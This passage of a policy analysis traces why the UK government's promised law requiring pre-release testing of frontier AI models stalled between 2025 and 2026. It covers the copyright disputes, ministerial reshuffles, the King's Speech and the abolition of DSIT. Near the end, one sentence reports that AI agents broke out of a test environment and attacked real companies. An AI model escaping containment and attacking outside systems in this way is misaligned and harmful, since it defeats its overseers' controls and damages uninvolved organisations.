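The only real disagreement is over whether there were any proposals to refine. The senior source said there were no hard proposals, and Vallance spoke only of discussions, but the spokesperson talked as if proposals existed and needed a little more work. Vallance's account is more reliable on this point because he was answering MPs' questions in a formal hearing.

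Refining the proposals was a poor reason to put off the consultation, even if it was the real one. Clark had told Parliament in October that the consultation was meant to improve the proposals before ministers brought them forward, and Vallance said in February that the government would consult "to work out exactly what it needs to look like". If the proposals still needed work in March, that was a reason to publish them and ask for comments.

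## June 2025: the bill is put off to the next session and made broader

In February, the Labour sources had said the bill would not come before the summer. On 7 June, The Guardian's *UK ministers delay AI regulation amid plans for more ‘comprehensive’ bill* (2025) reported that ministers had put off regulating AI by at least another year. Kyle now intended to introduce a "comprehensive" bill, covering copyright as well as safety, in the next parliamentary session. Several unnamed sources thought the King's Speech opening that session could come in May 2026.

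The new date was vague because a minister can introduce a bill at any point in a session, so "the next session" could mean May 2026 or some time in 2027. It was also only when Parliament would start work on the bill, so any law would come later. Two days later the analyst firm TechMarketView (2025) wrote that the plan "could delay implementation until May 2026", but even on the earliest timetable MPs would only just have received the bill by then.

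### What Kyle said himself

Kyle had been talking for two weeks about a "comprehensive" law on copyright. On 22 May he told MPs he was proposing "a comprehensive solution in legislation", according to Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025), the official record of the debate. He spoke about artists, licences and investment, and did not mention AISI or the testing of models. In *UK's AI copyright fight can be resolved with 'comprehensive' law, minister says*, Hersey (2025) took him to mean a law that would settle the dispute between AI developers and copyright owners.

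In the same debate, the Labour MP Bayo Alaba asked when the government would bring forward "the promised AI and IP [intellectual property] Bill". Kyle would not give a date, replying that the legislative programme was in the hands of the King and the Leader of the House, and that he had perhaps already "stretched the boundaries of the clarity with which I am allowed to speak".

On 8 June, the day after the newspaper report, he told Sky News, "We are going to legislate for AI going forward," and said the government would use "the same legislation" to modernise copyright, according to LBC's *Minister says AI ‘does lie’ but defends Government amid copyright row* (2025). He did not say whether the law would still require companies to submit their most powerful models for testing.

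Kyle's own words therefore support the plan for a single law, but not the date. The next session and the delay of at least a year come from the Guardian's account of what he intended, and May 2026 comes from its unnamed sources. Other publications soon attributed the date to Kyle. TechMarketView wrote that he had "confirmed" the plan, and by 17 July the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) was telling clients he had "stated" that the government was postponing the bill until the next session. He had given no such date in the Commons on 22 May, and LBC's account of his interviews that weekend doesn't include one.

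His colleague Chris Bryant, the minister for data protection, would not confirm it either. On 10 June Sir Julian Smith asked him for a timeline and a "vehicle", meaning a bill that could carry the copyright measures. "The right hon. Gentleman knows that I am not going to do that," Bryant answered, according to Hansard. Two weeks later an MP asked when the government's AI proposals would appear. Hansard records Bryant's reply that the government would introduce them "as soon as we have legislative proposals on AI", which suggests it did not yet have any.

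These refusals are only weak evidence against the newspaper's account, because the government's rules discourage ministers from promising a bill for a future session before it has a place in the programme. According to Hansard, a peer said in the Lords in July that the government had "pushed back the timeline of the promised AI Bill", and the minister who replied did not dispute it.

### The dispute over the data bill

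The pressure on Kyle came from the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which dealt with matters such as digital identity checks and the sharing of customer data and contained nothing on frontier AI. It was going through Parliament while officials were still reading the replies to the copyright consultation, so peers had a chance to act on copyright before ministers did. Baroness Kidron, a film director who sits in the Lords without a party, led the attempt.

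Both Houses must agree on the same text before a bill can become law, so a disputed bill passes back and forth between them. On 12 May peers defeated the government by 272 votes to 125, according to UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025), and on 19 May by 289 to 118. Both times they wanted to make AI companies reveal which copyrighted works they had used. The Commons refused, and on 2 June peers voted by 242 to 116 for something milder: UK Parliament records an amendment requiring ministers to publish a draft bill on copyright and AI. They insisted on it two days later. (The Guardian described that week's amendment as a disclosure rule, which was what peers had wanted in May.)

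Ministers made concessions as the defeats mounted. They had already offered to assess the economic impact of their copyright proposals, according to Complete Music Update's *Seeking to keep copyright and AI out of the Data Bill* (2025). On 22 May Kyle added working groups of artists and technologists, and said he regretted seeming to take a side. On 2 June Baroness Jones promised to publish the assessment and a report on AI's use of copyright works within nine months of the bill becoming law, instead of twelve, according to Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025).

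Peers still did not know when the government would legislate, and Kidron complained in the same debate that ministers "have offered no timeline". On Friday 6 June, *Letter from the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (Kyle, 2025) also offered committee chairs a working group of MPs and peers. Dame Meg Hillier, one of the chairs, later told the Commons that the emails had gone to an unmonitored inbox late that night, so ministers seem to have been working in a hurry. On 7 June, the Guardian published its report of a bill in the next session.

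Kyle came close to admitting that the Lords had pushed him into promising legislation. On 22 May an MP asked whether he would have set out his alternatives in such detail without the peers' persistence. According to Hansard, Kyle acknowledged the point but said he had made many of the same statements before, less pointedly. The Guardian's government source also linked the new plan to the dispute, saying work on copyright would "begin in earnest once the data bill passes".

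The peers' amendment may explain the new date. It would have required ministers to publish a draft bill within three months of the copyright report, which was due nine months after the data bill became law. The deadline would therefore have been about June 2026. A bill in the session expected to open in May 2026 would have given peers roughly the timing they wanted, without legally obliging ministers to deliver it.

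If the date was a bargaining offer, there is little sign that it persuaded the Lords. Kidron had told peers on 4 June, before the newspaper report, that she would accept whatever the Commons decided next. The Lords gave way on 11 June and the bill became law on 19 June, according to Vaz (2025), an MP who summarised its last stages. Ministers may have cared more about reassuring artists and their own backbenchers. But Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, called the government's latest concessions a "thinly veiled attempt to kick the can down the road".

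### The case for one broad bill

On 3 June, Bryant made the official case for a broad law, using arguments about copyright. Forcing AI companies to disclose what they had used would achieve nothing, he argued, unless the law also said what happened to a company that refused. Ministers would also have to decide whether copyright should protect material that AI produces, and who would own it. According to Hansard, he said it was better to "legislate in the round" than to deal with one part of the problem in the data bill.

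That is a reasonable argument for putting all the copyright changes in one bill, but not for including model testing in it. AISI can test whether a model helps people make biological weapons regardless of whether its developer has paid novelists for using their books. The Guardian's government source came nearest to explaining the combination, saying "we can use that vehicle to find a solution on copyright". By that account, ministers added copyright because the AI bill they already planned was a convenient place for it.

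Covering copyright and frontier AI in one bill was probably convenient for the department. Places in the legislative programme are scarce, and Bryant told MPs that there were "plenty of other priorities for legislation". The department had just promised artists a law, and it might well have preferred to add copyright to the frontier AI bill, for which it already hoped to get a place, than to bid for a second one. But in 2024 Kyle had reportedly assured technology companies that the frontier AI bill would not become a "Christmas tree bill", and copyright was a very large addition.

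The argument for a broader bill also came too late to explain the original delay, because Vallance was still describing a bill confined to frontier AI in February 2025. One earlier hint of a wider law came from Clark's conference remarks of September 2024, which she soon corrected. Taylor Wessing read them as a sign that AI legislation "could well go further" than frontier safety. Copyright can therefore explain why the plan changed in mid-2025, but not why ministers missed their Christmas 2024 target or why they had still published no consultation by the spring.

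### Why the wider bill was likely to take longer

Adding copyright to the bill meant waiting for work that was not needed for rules on frontier AI. On 10 June Bryant said that ministers would study the consultation responses and publish their impact assessment before considering legislation. Osborne Clarke noted that the new Act gave them nine months from 19 June 2025 for the assessment and the report, so they had until March 2026.

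The timing of the copyright report fitted badly with a King's Speech in May. Under the timetable in the Cabinet Office's guide, departments would have had to bid in July or August 2025 for a place in the session, more than six months before ministers had to say what they wanted to do about copyright. Even with a place, DSIT would have had about two months between the report and the speech to agree a policy and have lawyers draft the bill. A combined bill in late 2026 or 2027 was much more realistic than one ready for the start of the session.

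More people also had to agree on the broader bill. DSIT shared the copyright work with the culture department, and the committee chair described the two departments as leading it jointly when their secretaries of state later gave evidence together, according to UK Parliament. The frontier AI bill would have bound a handful of companies that already accepted testing, whereas the copyright consultation had drawn about 11,500 responses, and Elton John, Paul McCartney and Kate Bush were campaigning against the government's plans. Bryant pointed out on 10 June that Labour had barely a fifth of the members of the Lords, where peers had just defeated it four times on copyright.

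Ministers also had no copyright policy to defend. Kyle had preferred to let AI companies train on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out, but he told the BBC on 8 June that he had "gone back to the drawing board". Bryant thought a licensing scheme would have to work differently for music, words and images. He needed the AI companies and the creative industries to reach a compromise, which the previous government had also tried to broker. When Dinenage reminded MPs of those talks, Kyle interjected that the Conservatives had cancelled them, and she replied that the AI companies had walked away.

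The data bill didn't reduce what the comprehensive AI bill had to cover. In *Letter from Baroness Jones to Lord Forsyth*, Jones (2025) corrected the impression she had given in the Lords that the government already had a specific power to legislate on transparency. Ministers would need to find that power elsewhere, and the comprehensive bill was the obvious place.

Adding copyright could also have improved the stalled frontier AI bill's chances of getting a place in the legislative programme. According to one Labour source, the bill was already a low priority in February, and testing rules had no advocate as famous as Elton John, who was campaigning on copyright. A large industry and a determined House of Lords also wanted copyright legislation soon. Pinsent Masons' *AI and copyright* predicted that pressure on ministers would grow as the new statutory deadlines approached.

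But it would still have had to wait for the copyright policy. Although widening the bill probably lengthened the time it needed, ministers did not have to delay the frontier AI consultation as well. They could have consulted on model testing in the summer of 2025, while the copyright working groups met, and combined the two subjects when both were ready.

### A consultation on a different bill

At London Tech Week in June, the government repeated its promise to legislate, according to City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy*. In July it finally gave a time limit for the consultation. Vallance told a peer on 2 July that ministers would launch it "later this year", and Clark gave an MP the same answer on 7 July, according to Parallel Parliament. Unlike "shortly" or "in due course", this set a deadline, which the government missed. In February 2026, Holmes (2026)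 was still complaining in *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* that ministers had produced neither a draft bill nor a consultation document.

Vallance's answer was less firm about legislation. In February he had said the government was "committed to bringing it forward", but now he said it was "looking at the case for legislation", according to Parallel Parliament. He still linked this to the manifesto commitment and AI's security risks.

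The subject of the consultation had changed too. In July 2024 Kyle had promised to consult on duties for the few developers of the most powerful models. On 21 July 2025 Vallance told peers that the consultation would be about "an AI Bill that would go across", according to Parallel Parliament. He seems to have meant a bill covering AI more generally, because he had just contrasted it with leaving regulation to existing regulators.

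During the same exchange, a peer complained that Google had released its Gemini 2.5 model in March without the safety card it had agreed to publish, which would have explained who had tested the model and how. The peer asked whether this added to the pressure to put testing into law. The minister praised AISI's work with the companies but did not say that the bill would make testing compulsory. He said it would be "very wrong to try to rush" the legislation and that rushing the consultation would lead to mistakes.

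Such caution makes sense for a broad bill that ministers had only recently decided on. It does little to explain why they had not consulted on the narrow bill, which Kyle had been ready to describe to technology companies a year earlier.

### Copyright and the American explanation

When the Guardian reported the copyright plan, it repeated its February explanation of why ministers had held back the short bill, and said they "now" wanted to add copyright. It quoted no new source for the American part of that explanation. The June report therefore adds a separate cause for the further delay without changing the evidence for the February explanation.

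The two could have reinforced each other. A minister worried about investors would have found it easier to accept another year's wait, and Kyle told MPs on 22 May that there was "an investment battle for Britain happening". Yet a law making AI companies disclose and pay for the copyrighted work they had used might well have cost them more than Kyle's testing bill, which he had said would impose no stricter conditions than they already accepted. A wish to please American companies would not easily explain adding copyright to the bill, unless ministers expected the bill never to arrive.

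Some peers suspected that the US was also influencing copyright policy. According to Hansard, Jones assured them on 4 June that the trade agreement with the United States contained "no side deals" on the subject. In July Vallance was less categorical about AI legislation, calling it "not a domestic but a global issue" that Britain had to deal with alongside colleagues in the US and the EU. That gave the US position some weight in the government's thinking, though no more than the EU's.

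In June 2025 ministers attached the testing law to copyright, the one AI subject on which they had just lost four votes. Ministers who urgently wanted a testing law would have had good reason to keep the two apart, so the decision suggests that the law had stopped being urgent to them before the peers began to vote.

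## September 2025 to May 2026: the next session opens without the bill

In early September 2025, before Kyle could introduce the comprehensive bill he had planned for the next session, Starmer moved him to the Department for Business and Trade and replaced him with Liz Kendall, who had been running the welfare department. By 8 September, Kyle was already in Washington for his new department. That day, *What next for UK tech, online safety and AI regulation* (Hersey and Figueiredo, 2025) described the outlook for technology companies as uncertain.

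Clark lost the AI brief too, and Kanishka Narayan took it over. MPA's *Policy Download* (2025), a newsletter for music publishers, suggested the changes might mean a "reset" in AI policy, and noted that Kendall's background was in social policy and public services. But Vallance, who had told peers in July that the consultation would begin that year, stayed on as science minister.

Outsiders still expected a bill. In her PoliticsHome article, Olney urged Kendall to seize a "unique opportunity" to deliver one. As late as 9 October, Chambers and Partners told company lawyers that a comprehensive bill could arrive in May 2026.

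A new minister often wants time to review what her predecessor left behind, and DSIT has a documented example. It had promised a road map for digital government by the summer of 2025. When the road map did not appear, one reason the department gave was that it had to match Kendall's priorities, according to Onwurah in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Secretary of State* (2025), the transcript of a hearing on 3 December. Kendall added that the autumn had been busy and that she wanted "a good slot" for the road map's good news. When pressed for a date, she said January.

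The reshuffle could have delayed the AI consultation by a few months in the same way, but it doesn't explain why only the road map got a new date. Kendall also told the MPs that her aims and Kyle's were "completely in alignment", although the priorities she listed did not include frontier AI. They were growth, then better public services, then children's online safety together with skills for workers.

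### The consultation "heralded" for autumn

In a Computer Weekly article in spring 2026, Lord Holmes complained that a consultation "heralded late last Autumn" had still not appeared. He very probably meant that ministers had earlier promised one for the autumn, rather than that they announced one in the autumn, because Clark and Vallance had promised in July to consult "later this year", which meant the autumn or early winter.

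Holmes's own question in the Lords on 17 November supports the same conclusion. He asked when the government would publish the consultation and when it would introduce a bill. Baroness Lloyd, a minister in both Kendall's department and Kyle's new one, gave neither date. According to Parallel Parliament (2025), she said the government would keep Parliament updated on "the timings of any consultations ahead of bringing forward any legislation". If ministers had just announced a consultation, Lloyd would be unlikely to have said "any consultations", and Holmes would not have needed to ask.

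By then the timetable for May was already in trouble. The Ada Lovelace Institute had calculated that the government could present draft legislation as early as April or May 2026 if it began consulting in late October, according to MLex's *UK businesses could see an AI bill by April 2026*. This outside estimate was optimistic, but it suggests that late October was roughly the last useful time to start, and Lloyd spoke about three weeks after that.

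She did announce one consultation that afternoon, on the government's digital identity scheme, and said it would open within weeks. DSIT also published a consultation paper on AI that year or early the next, about a project called the AI Growth Lab. Neither was the consultation Kyle had promised, which had still not appeared by the end of the year.

### "Specific areas" instead of one bill

Kendall gave her first substantial answer about the bill at the end of the December hearing, which had overrun. MPs had been asking about "assurance", which means checking that AI products do what their makers claim. Onwurah asked for a "yes or no" on whether there would be an AI bill before there was an assurance market.

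Kendall chose neither. She said she had in mind "specific areas where we may need to act", not one "big all-encompassing Bill", and gave protecting children online as an example. Onwurah replied, "That sounds like a no," and moved on to another subject.

Reports soon made Kendall's answer sound firmer than it was. Hersey (2025), in *UK govt more focused on specific legislation than an AI bill*, reported that Kendall did not expect an overarching bill in the next session, but she hadn't mentioned the next session in that exchange. Two weeks later, the *December AI policy update* (2025) from Influence, a magazine for public relations people, carried the headline "AI bill scrapped". The text beneath it was more cautious, citing a report by Tom Bristow of Politico that the bill was looking very unlikely and saying Kendall had "all but" confirmed it.

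Kendall turned down the comprehensive bill of June 2025. The short bill that Labour had originally planned was much narrower, and someone who preferred targeted laws to a single large one could consistently have gone back to it. Kendall's answer might even sound like an argument for doing so if it is read without its context.

She gave no sign of wanting to. According to Influence, Politico reported that instead of a bill, the government would use the Online Safety Act against harms from AI, amend a policing bill to deal with child sexual abuse material, and let AISI continue its work. Only the last has much to do with the most powerful models, and it continued the voluntary arrangement that Labour had promised to replace.

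### The AI Growth Lab

The government did propose an AI Growth Lab that autumn. It would run trials, usually called sandboxes, in which companies could test AI products under relaxed rules while regulators supervised. Lloyd told peers in November that the lab would "look across all sectors" and let regulators work together on a fast-changing technology.

In March 2026 Emran Mian, DSIT's most senior civil servant, described the consultation paper to the Lords. Officials had asked AI companies where regulation "may be getting in the way of your growth", according to the Science and Technology Committee's *Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026). DSIT was therefore able to consult AI companies about regulation, but it still hadn't asked them about the duties it had said it would impose on a few of them.

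Ministers presented the Growth Lab as part of their general approach to AI, not explicitly as a replacement for the bill. When Holmes pressed her for a law covering the whole economy, Lloyd mentioned the Growth Lab as one of several reasons to think AI was already regulated. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), an uncorrected transcript, records Narayan listing it alongside AISI and quick action on particular harms in his evidence in February 2026. He said that "static forms of regulation" might not suit the way the technology was going.

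The Growth Lab could not have replaced the frontier AI bill in practice. A sandbox helps a company, such as a hospital supplier, try out a product that current rules make difficult to use, but it gives AISI no right to examine a new model before its developer releases it. The government could have had both, and offering relaxed rules alongside new duties might have helped a minister reassure investors. But mentioning the Growth Lab in reply to a question about the missing AI bill made it sound as though something was on the way.

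### What ministers thought was urgent

Narayan's evidence gives a better idea than Kendall's of why the short bill had lost its appeal. Baroness Chakrabarti asked him which regulators could stop a company deploying an AI system if they found serious risks in its design. He pointed to the Data (Use and Access) Act's conditions on automated decisions, and said most other regulation worked by checking compliance after release. He added that AISI could examine models beforehand and help companies reduce the risks. He called the combination "an appropriate starting position".

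He had just come back from an AI summit in India, which he contrasted with Britain's 2023 safety summit at Bletchley Park. The Bletchley conversation had been "very insular, elite", he said, with some 250 people talking about "super long-term risk". He was glad that governments were now concentrating on existing harms, such as those to children and to women and girls.

The frontier AI bill followed the Bletchley approach of addressing the risks of the next models before anyone was hurt. Narayan did not say this was why the bill had stalled, and he praised AISI's work on such risks. Still, a minister who sees the move away from long-term risk as progress is unlikely to fight to get a law about it into the legislative programme.

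Baroness Jones had promised the consultation to the Lords in 2024 as a minister. By 3 March she had left government and was sitting on the committee that questioned Kendall that day. She reminded Kendall that ministers had once said they would put AISI on a statutory footing. She asked whether that was still the intention and, if not, what the institute could do if it found something really dangerous.

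Mian answered first, saying that the department was relying on collaboration with the companies, which had been "very successful so far", and that developers had strengthened their models' safeguards after hearing from AISI. He named no power that the institute could use if a company refused. Kendall then talked about chatbots and children. According to the Science and Technology Committee, Jones asked whether the plan was to act case by case "rather than have an overall statutory responsibility". Kendall said "Yes" and that she was looking at individual cases "where we can see that this is causing problems".

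This is much clearer than her answer in December, because Jones had asked specifically about the frontier sector. Vallance, who had told MPs a year earlier that the bill would put AISI on a statutory footing, sat with her but did not speak during the exchange. Kendall's test also works against a law of this kind almost by definition, because models are examined before release to find problems before anyone can see their effects.

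The department moved faster on chatbots. Kendall told MPs in December that officials had found gaps in the Online Safety Act and that she would legislate if necessary. By late February the government was seeking powers in the Crime and Policing Bill, which was already going through Parliament, and on 2 March it opened a large consultation on children's lives online. The comparison isn't quite fair on parliamentary time, because a new testing regime would have been harder to add to an existing bill than a clause on chatbots. But it is fair on consultation, since the department opened one within about three months of Kendall's statement.

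### Thirty-seven bills

The King opened the new session on 13 May 2026. The government announced 37 bills, according to LabourList's *King's Speech*, and none was an AI bill. Lawyers writing for Mondaq, a legal commentary site, called AI legislation "conspicuous in its absence". Holmes had predicted two months earlier that there would be no AI bill.

AI did appear in other bills. The most important for AI companies was the Regulating for Growth Bill, which would create powers to set up sandboxes across the economy. According to the government's briefing notes, as quoted by Mondaq, these would allow "responsible testing and adoption" of AI products where existing rules "currently slow innovation". The idea behind the Growth Lab was therefore in the programme within about six months of Lloyd describing it as new, but the duties on frontier developers, promised in the manifesto almost two years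 before, were still missing.

In February Holmes listed four subjects on which he said the government had indicated that targeted legislation "may be required": frontier AI, copyright, the Growth Lab and chatbots. His list should be treated with some caution, because he was campaigning for his own broad AI law and his later article changed the wording to "is required". By May the Crime and Policing Bill covered chatbots and the Regulating for Growth Bill covered the Growth Lab, but no bill covered frontier AI or copyright, the two halves of Kyle's comprehensive bill.

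The 37 included several draft bills, among them one on ticket touts, so a shortage of places does not convincingly explain why frontier AI was left out. Ministers could have promised a draft bill on it if they had wanted to show progress without being ready to legislate. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which had reportedly taken the AI bill's place in 2024, was still unfinished, and the government carried it over into the new session.

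None of this formally ended Kyle's plan, but ministers would now have had to bid late for a place in the next session. They had not held the consultation, and the Secretary of State had said in March that she preferred to go case by case.

### Testing the copyright explanation

The official reason for waiting that autumn had been copyright. In the November debate, a peer who chairs a society that collects royalties for authors asked whether the talks between AI companies and the creative industries would be "rendered meaningless" without a bill in 2026. Lloyd said it was "premature" to decide the content or timing of legislation before those talks finished. Hersey (2025), in *No UK AI bill timeline until copyright discussion complete, minister says*, took this to cover any overarching AI law. But the peer had asked about copyright, so Lloyd may have been referring only to copyright legislation.

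If she did mean the whole bill, the explanation can be checked against the deadline for the reports required by the Data (Use and Access) Act. Kendall told MPs in December that she would report in full, and respond to the copyright consultation, by 18 March 2026. In the meantime, four working groups of technologists and artists were meeting on technical standards, transparency, licensing and protections for creators.

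Sixteen days after Lloyd had called it premature to decide the nature of legislation, Kendall told MPs that she was thinking of specific measures instead of one big bill. One of the four working groups had yet to meet, and the report was still fifteen weeks away. Narayan defended the existing approach to frontier models in February, and Kendall confirmed the case-by-case plan on 3 March, still before the deadline. The reports therefore can't have been the reason ministers turned against a general bill.

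The copyright dispute explains fairly well why the speech included no *copyright* legislation. Even if the reports had settled the dispute, there would have been very little time to agree a policy and win a place in it.

That reasoning doesn't apply to model testing. Copyright had held up the frontier AI rules only because Kyle had put both into the same bill. Once Kendall decided to legislate subject by subject, she could have gone ahead with testing while the copyright talks continued. Instead, she told the Lords committee that she would act where she saw problems. The simplest explanation for the omission in May is that ministers thought the voluntary arrangement was working and no longer saw making it compulsory as a priority.

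### The leadership crisis

The speech came during a crisis for Starmer. He had given a "reset" speech on 11 May after bad local elections, and LabourList reported on the day of the King's Speech that Wes Streeting, the Health Secretary, was expected to resign within a day to force a leadership contest. *The King's Speech* (2026), an analysis by the technology industry's trade association, techUK, warned that some of the government's bills might not survive "this unstable period".

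That warning concerned the bills in the programme, and neither techUK nor LabourList connected the crisis with the missing AI bill. The dates also make the crisis an unlikely cause. Kendall had described her approach in December and March, and ministers would normally have fixed the list of bills by mid-April. A weak Prime Minister may have been less inclined to quarrel with large technology companies that spring, but the decision to leave the bill out had almost certainly been made by the time his colleagues were openly discussing his replacement.

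## Mid-2026: unfinished work on a testing law and the end of the department

On 20 July 2026, ten weeks after Starmer's "reset" speech, the King asked Andy Burnham, a former mayor of Greater Manchester, to form a government. One of Burnham's first acts was to abolish DSIT, the department responsible for the frontier AI bill. On 18 September the Guardian reported, citing people briefed on the plans, that senior ministers had begun work on an AI safety law before Starmer left. They were reviewing the government's existing powers and considering whether it could make developers submit their models for testing before release, the central idea of the earlier bill. The work lapsed in the turmoil of Starmer's last months.

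In the spring, Kendall had told peers that she would act case by case, and her officials had praised the voluntary arrangement. If the Guardian's sources were right, she or some of her senior colleagues had doubts about that approach by the summer.

### How far the work got

The work seems to have been at a very early stage. Two years after the election, ministers were again considering whether they could compel developers, a question that Labour's manifesto had supposedly settled. Lawyers therefore had no agreed policy to draft from, and the work that lapsed was probably a review and perhaps some options for ministers, rather than a bill.

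The review did concern the stronger version of the original bill's main duty, which would require companies to hand over the model itself, not just their own test results.

Ministers had a practical reason to start with existing powers, because using one would have avoided the need for a new bill. But a thorough review would probably have shown that they needed new legislation. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that regulators lack the power to test AI systems before release, and that the laws which could apply to AI focus on users rather than designers, according to LBC's *UK 'ill-equipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI, committee warns*.

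The work probably began in spring 2026, although the evidence is indirect. Kendall defended the case-by-case approach on 3 March, and ministers would normally have settled the list of bills for the May King's Speech by mid-April. The lack of an AI bill in the speech is easier to explain if the review started around then, too late for a bill to be included, than if it started much earlier. There is no sign that ministers planned a consultation.

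### What ministers were saying at the time

Ministers said nothing in public to suggest that they were considering compulsory testing. Asked in May how the government was making sure that companies developed AI responsibly, Narayan cited AISI, a larger industry for checking AI products, and "robust regulation at the point of use", according to Westminster Brief, a site that republishes parliamentary proceedings. Regulation at the point of use applies to organisations that use an AI system, such as banks and hospitals, while testing before release applies to the company that built it.

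In June a minister was still presenting the voluntary arrangement as a success. According to Parallel Parliament, the minister told the Lords that AISI had been "one of only a handful of organisations" with access to two powerful Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, before their release.

The most direct question came on 16 July, four days before Starmer's government ended, when a peer pointed out that AISI had no powers to compel companies to engage with it and asked when there would be AI regulation. Parallel Parliament records the minister's reply that "we will legislate where we need to" and that rules should fit the particular sector using AI. Pressed again for an AI bill at the end of the exchange, she said the government would "always look at whether there are regulatory or legislative gaps". Her answers could have come from a minister who knew of a confidential review or from one whose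 government had no plans for a bill. Another peer asked whether the new Prime Minister knew of and supported the policy of relying on existing regulators. The minister answered the rest of his question but not that part.

The silence is weak evidence against the Guardian's account, because governments rarely announce a review that might come to nothing. The timing is a better reason for caution. By mid-September OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked real companies, and peers were complaining that Starmer's government had never delivered the AI law it promised, as lawyers writing for Mondaq described. Anyone who had served in that government had an interest in saying it had been about to act. But the people briefed on the plans may have been officials or outsiders with no such interest, and they claimed only that work had begun.

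A testing law had also become more relevant. In June a minister could cite Anthropic's co-operation as evidence that the voluntary system worked. According to the Mondaq lawyers, Anthropic had decided by September not to submit a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, to AISI before release. The kind of law ministers had reportedly been considering would have prevented Anthropic from declining.

### Whether the turmoil explains it

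The leadership crisis is a plausible reason why this work stopped. A new duty on large American companies would have needed agreement across the Cabinet, whose members were preoccupied from May with who would lead them. Less contentious work continued. According to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, Kendall told MPs on 8 July that she had published a charter for women in research the week before. On 16 July the government was still setting up an institute to study the economics of AI.

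A change of Prime Minister can interrupt a review for a few weeks, but it does not easily explain why the work should have been lost for good. Burnham led the same party with the same manifesto, and he kept and promoted Narayan, who had been the minister responsible for AI since September 2025. The officials who had worked on the review presumably still had their files. After an interruption of a few weeks, somebody has to decide whether to resume the review.

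### The end of DSIT

The government announced the break-up on 21 July. The science and business work went to an enlarged business department under Jonathan Reynolds, which was renamed the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (DBIST). Online safety, telecoms and the Government Digital Service, which builds the state's online services, went to the culture department under Lisa Nandy. The rest went to Louise Haigh's Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and co-ordinates the other departments.

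The Cabinet Office received the work closest to the frontier AI bill. According to its fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), published on 22 July, it took over AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and AISI. Burnham also created an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which combines Downing Street and the core of the Cabinet Office. He gave it a new AI Taskforce with an adviser to the Prime Minister. The taskforce's stated job is to drive AI strategy and "unlock the opportunities" for growth, prosperity and public services. The fact sheet does not mention regulation or a bill.

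Other accounts put part of the bill's subject in the business department. Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* includes AI regulation in DBIST's expanded work. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) reports that Tom Loosemore, a co-founder of the Government Digital Service, understood that DBIST would oversee "frontier and emerging technologies" while the new centre ran AISI and the taskforce. MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026), summarising the official statement, instead reported that AI policy as a whole was moving to the Cabinet Office.

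Narayan's new job is split in the same way. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* describes it as a joint post between the Cabinet Office and the business department, with the right to attend Cabinet. That is probably why reports differed on which of the two he had joined.

A small team of policy officials and departmental lawyers would instruct Parliamentary Counsel on any bill. Parliamentary Counsel, who would draft it, were never part of DSIT, so the break-up did not affect them, but the policy team had to move. On 6 August it was still not officially settled where DSIT's teams would go. Markson (2026), in *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup*, reported that Onwurah had written to all three secretaries of state asking whether a list of team moves published in the media was accurate. She wanted an answer by 21 August.

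The Cabinet Office is more likely to take on the bill, because it has AISI and the overall strategy, and a law on testing models would largely be about AISI's powers. But if the officials who work on regulation went to DBIST, the two departments would have to write it together, with Narayan as the link between them.

It matters which of them leads, because DBIST exists to help companies start, grow and invest, so it has good reason to share the worry about deterring AI companies that the Guardian's sources described in February 2025. Rachel Coldicutt, a technology consultant, told Ball she expected Reynolds to spend the coming period looking for inward investment. The Cabinet Office has less reason to share that worry, and it is closer to a Prime Minister who by 30 November was telling MPs that AI was at a "tipping point", according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is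 at an AI tipping point* (2026).

### The argument over the break-up

Matt Clifford, who had written the AI Opportunities Action Plan and advised both Starmer and Rishi Sunak, objected to the department's abolition before the government had confirmed it. He posted that it "would be a big mistake" because reorganising the most senior science and technology officials "wastes time and energy that's desperately needed for the actual substance", according to Times Higher Education's *DSIT’s likely abolition criticised by university and tech leaders* (2026). Hogarth, the chair of AISI, agreed, saying that such changes "basically distract departments for a year".

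Both men knew the department well and had reasons to want it kept, though that doesn't make them wrong about how long reorganisations take. DSIT funded Hogarth's institute. Clifford chaired ARIA, a state agency that funds ambitious research, and Onwurah later questioned, in a letter published by UK Parliament, how he could keep that post while taking a senior role at Anthropic.

The most detailed criticism came from the Institute for Government, an independent think tank. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Dunlop argued that DSIT had just got through the disruption of its creation in 2023 and could consider AI "in the round", alongside other technologies. The AI minister's responsibilities were now split between two departments. She wrote that reorganising departments can cost hundreds of millions of pounds, including lost productivity, and called this reorganisation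 a mistake.

The government replied that technology was no longer a separate subject. Its fact sheet called technology and innovation "the foundation of all future industry, culture, and public service delivery", and the government argued that they therefore belonged in the departments responsible for those areas. According to Computer Weekly, a minister in the Lords defended "a bold restructuring" that had elevated AI to the centre of government. Onwurah was worried about the details but thought the idea of embedding technology across government "has merit".

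The government's argument for the change is stronger on the frontier AI bill than its critics allowed. DSIT had been in charge for two years without producing a bill or a consultation. Gavin Freeguard, a former programme director at the Institute for Government, told Ball that the department's faults included "slow progress in key policy areas" and too much deference to American technology companies. A minister who attends Cabinet, with AISI in the Prime Minister's own part of government, is in principle better placed to get a contested bill into the legislative programme. That advantage depends on someone at the centre of government wanting the law, and the government's published case for the change was about growth and public services.

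### How much delay the reorganisation can explain

Nearly everyone expected the break-up to cause delays. Howse and Figueiredo (2026) report in *What will the UK tech ministry's abolition mean for policy and regulation?* that critics warned legislation could stall, although supporters hoped for better co-ordination eventually. A consultant who works closely with the government told Ball that he had given up on getting anything done before September or October. Raconteur cited industry estimates of a six-month delay, and Hogarth's estimate of a year would extend it to the summer of 2027.

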